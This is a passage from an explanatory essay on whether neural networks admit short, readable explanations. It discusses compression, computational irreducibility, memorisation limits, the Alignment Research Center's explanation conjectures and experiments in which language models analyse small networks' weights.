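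A short description may also be unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is generally no easier to understand than the original file. A phone book is long and hard to shorten, but anyone can understand it. Even if the compression argument worked for language models, someone would still have to show that people could understand the shorter description.

The length of an explanation also depends on how much error people will accept. An explanation that reproduced every output to the last decimal place would have to include a lot of noise. The formula for how a network does modular addition is short partly because it is only approximate.

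### Terabytes and paragraphs

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question whether an advanced model can be explained briefly enough for a person to keep the explanation in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, so it would have to be about a billion times shorter than the weights. They think that if this were possible, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. They also argue that condensing a model means losing its rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

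This argument is convincing when applied to a one-paragraph explanation, but people can read a long explanation in parts, as programmers do with large programs. Bushnaq expects the parts of a network to be separable too, like the programs running on a laptop.

Length still matters even when people read an explanation in parts. Someone reading a kilobyte a minute without stopping would take about 1,900 years to read a terabyte, and nearly two years to read a description a thousand times shorter. People would probably consult a full explanation of a large model as they do an encyclopedia, rather than read it from beginning to end.

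A short text can also convey a lot to someone who already knows the subject. A person who has played Breakout can learn most of what there is to know about Astra's network from one sentence: "It works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there."

Developers might also be able to simplify their models. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani asked GPT-6 Astra to shrink the last convolutional layer of trained photo classifiers, without giving it any photographs. Astra cut the layer from 128 channels to as few as 12 and passed all 50 tests. These were small classifiers, so the result doesn't show how much of a large language model is redundant.

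Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. But this shows only that nobody had found such rules by thinking about pedestrians. A trained network might contain rules that people had missed, as the AlphaZero study suggests.

The point about rare cases is harder to answer. A summary of a model's usual behavior will leave out exceptions, but an explanation of the mechanism behind that behavior can sometimes predict them. The bracket-counting circuit, for example, predicted errors on long lists, though so far such successes involve narrow tasks.

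AI Frontiers' essay recommends studying networks as meteorologists study weather, through large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory of that sort. It would predict overall quantities, such as how a network's error falls as the network grows, and would omit most detail by design. They compare a theory that described everything to a map as big as the world. Such laws could be short and true of many networks, but they would not explain how a particular model answers a particular question.

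### Computation without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, gives another reason for doubt in the 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to carry out every step. A standard example is Rule 30, which turns one row of 0s and 1s into the next:

new cell = left neighbour ⊕ (cell or right neighbour)

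As before, ⊕ means "exactly one of the two". Starting from a single 1 surrounded by 0s, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The pattern soon looks random, and Wolfram believes that nobody can find a distant row without computing essentially all the rows before it.

In Wolfram's view, training works by finding pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together and perform the task. Wolfram compares this to building a wall from rough stones instead of bricks, where no general principle explains the shape and place of each stone. Wolfram's evidence comes from simple systems, related to Rule 30, that learned tasks through random changes and often solved them in ways that made no obvious sense.

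Irreducibility limits prediction more than description. The formula above describes Rule 30 completely, even though the thousandth row is hard to predict. Something similar may be true when a language model generates a long answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. There may be no way to find the thousandth token without generating the first 999, but people could still have a readable account of how the model produces each one.

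The more worrying possibility is that the weights themselves have no design, so that any explanation of a single step would just list its individual parts. Wolfram's small systems show that a search can produce such solutions, but not that training language models usually does. Networks with different starting weights often learn the same structures, such as circles for modular addition and induction heads for copying, which would be surprising if their weights had no design.

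### Stored facts

A network also has to store facts, and unrelated facts cannot be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all. Suppose a model stores the birthdays of a million people. There are 366 possible dates, so each birthday takes about 8.5 bits and the whole table takes about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. If the dates follow no pattern, no description of the table can be much shorter.

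Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can hold in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025). They trained transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

That is as much data as 6,000 novels in plain text. A model whose weights fill a terabyte, at 16 bits each, has 500 billion weights and could store 225 gigabytes. If it were full of unrelated facts, a complete description would have to be nearly that long, so a paragraph would not be enough. But these figures are upper limits, because a model trained on ordinary text also uses its weights for grammar, reasoning and other general skills.

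In the debate, Segerie raised a similar objection about chess. Strong players memorise some endgames, and a network may do the same, so there may be no short description of its play. Bushnaq replied that stored facts are the easy part, because they are "just a database". To understand how a model answers questions about birthdays, a person only needs to know that it finds the name and returns the stored date. They don't need to memorise the dates, because they can look them up in the table. Bushnaq thought the hard part was explaining how the model selects which fact to look up and when.

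This is a good answer if researchers can separate the table from everything else. But many facts may share the same weights in a network, whereas each entry in a phone book has its own line. The model may also mix these facts with rules of thumb. For example, it might predict that someone called Giovanni was born in Italy without having stored anything about that person. A readable explanation would have to show which answers come from the table and which from such rules.

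### Explanations for programs instead of people

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, wants explanations that a computer program can use, even if people can't understand them. It believes such explanations exist for every network. This belief comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s instead of the expected 10%, for example, mathematicians would look for a reason and expect to find one.

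The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are networks of logic gates in which different inputs always produce different outputs. Each circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

The conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

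- for every C that has the property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice string represents the explanation, and V checks it.

P counts as an outrageous coincidence because it would almost never arise by chance. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs were random, each would end in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that none of them did would be

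(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, and the chance is about one in 100 trillion. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns every final zero into a one. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has the property, there is a reason for it that can be written as a reasonably short string.

The 99% threshold allows V to make mistakes, so the advice is closer to a good argument than to a proof. With 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck.

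ARC sees a trained network's accuracy as a similar coincidence, since random weights would almost never produce it. But the conjecture covers only one property of logic circuits, and it extends to neural networks only by analogy. A polynomial limit on length also allows very long explanations. A quadratic limit, for example, would allow a length of a trillion for a circuit of size one million, although ARC expects a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size to be enough.

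### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a more practical goal. One way to estimate how often a model's output would be catastrophic is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs. ARC wants to analyse the model's structure instead and get an estimate at least as accurate in about the same time.

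Knowing a computation's structure can save a great deal of work. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. The estimates would take about 3 million samples in total, whereas finding even one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

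The matching sampling principle says that every network architecture M has an estimator G, and that every setting of the weights θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ. The network receives a context c and a random input x, and G has to estimate the network's average output over x. For every tolerance ε, three things must hold:

- G takes no longer than a constant times the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
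- Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than sampling would give: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic, which means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples.

With ε = 0.01, G has about as much time as 10,000 runs would take. If the output is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, its variance is 0.25, so the typical error can be at most √(0.0001 × 0.25) = 0.005. The random contexts prevent π from just containing the answer to a single question.

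ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would suggest that it always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator that found no reason for the pattern would change its prediction only for those 100 inputs, so with n-bit inputs it would estimate an average of 100/2ⁿ. Mechanistic estimates do not have to hold in the worst case, unlike the compact proofs for small networks.

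ARC says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, so the principle could be true even if no readable explanation existed. The principle is also a much weaker claim than Bushnaq's, since it does not require a description shorter than the weights.

Under a second version of the principle, an algorithm can also find the explanation, in about the time it takes to train the network. The algorithm would track the weights during training and build the explanation as they develop. Without such an algorithm, the explanation might exist but be of no practical use.

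### ARC's prospects in 2026

By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a mechanistic method that matched sampling on one geometry problem. The problem is to estimate the size of the region where many random half-spaces overlap (a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary). ARC had extended the method to some other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. These problems are much simpler than a trained language model.

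*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by ARC's new executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director considers less likely than not. The director puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, the director sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

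Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind, which supports the first bet. But they found those results by hand, which may have favoured results that people could explain. Training produces behaviours that depend on up to trillions of weights. For example, the essay notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody can work out that rate by analysing its weights.

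Models trained on real data pose another difficulty. No analysis of a network's arithmetic could derive that "Obama" often follows "Barack", because that is a fact about the world. *Returning to ARC* therefore lists as an unmet goal separating what a model has learned about its environment from how it computes. Bushnaq's database reply depends on a similar separation.

### Machine readers of weights

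Language models can now read small networks directly, which could make long explanations more useful, because the models might search the weights for something that people can then check. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave Astra recurrent networks that each contained six counters, and asked after how many steps the outputs would repeat. The answer could exceed 10 trillion, but a permitted run covered only 1,024 steps. Astra read the counters from the weights and solved the problem with the Chinese remainder theorem, without running any of the networks. For example, counters with periods of 7, 11 and 13 first return to their starting point together after 1,001 steps. Astra was right in all 20 cases, and a person can check each step of the solution.

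A program had written those weights, but Astra also found exact simplifications in trained weights. In one task, it had to merge two photo classifiers, each with 128 ReLU units in its final section. It found that about 110 of the units in each had no negative weights or constants and received no negative inputs. ReLU never changes the value of such a unit, so Astra could replace all of them with one small linear map that gives the same output for every possible photograph. This pattern was easier to find because the task description mentioned that some units were trained with non-negative weights.

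Astra's failures often came from assumptions it hadn't checked. It had to combine pairs of dog or cat breeds into single classes, and it averaged the two breeds' weights or blended them in a similar way. This failed on all ten networks because a photograph shows only one of the breeds, so the averaged weights give it too low a score. When the researchers told Astra that the layer's inputs are never negative, it took the larger of each pair of weights instead and succeeded on eight of the ten.

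*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on similar tasks, with grading rules fixed in advance. Opus recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, and it found the main copying head in small language models in all 15 runs. But when asked which language those models had been trained on, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one of the three models had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters. Kundu concludes that Opus can read structures it recognises, but gives a common answer when asked about training data.

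Ahmed exposed the same habit by changing the order of a classifier's outputs. The network sorted photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten types of object, including cars, ships, cats and frogs. Opus correctly found from the weights that four of the outputs formed a group. These were the vehicles in their new positions. But Opus named the outputs from its memory of the dataset, using the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses.

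A short machine-written explanation may therefore depend on the reader's existing knowledge for much of its content. Human explanations do too, but a researcher can ask a person to justify each step, and can similarly test a machine's explanation by changing the network so that familiar assumptions no longer hold.

A machine could also learn to use weights without explaining them. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model with 3 billion parameters that learned to predict the outputs of small transformers from their weights. Its accuracy stalled at 45%, but reached 99.0% on new networks when the researchers broke the calculation into steps. Running the small transformers would give the same outputs. To help explain a transformer, a language model like this would have to answer questions that running the transformer cannot settle, such as whether it will ever behave in a certain way,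 and give reasons that people or another program could check.
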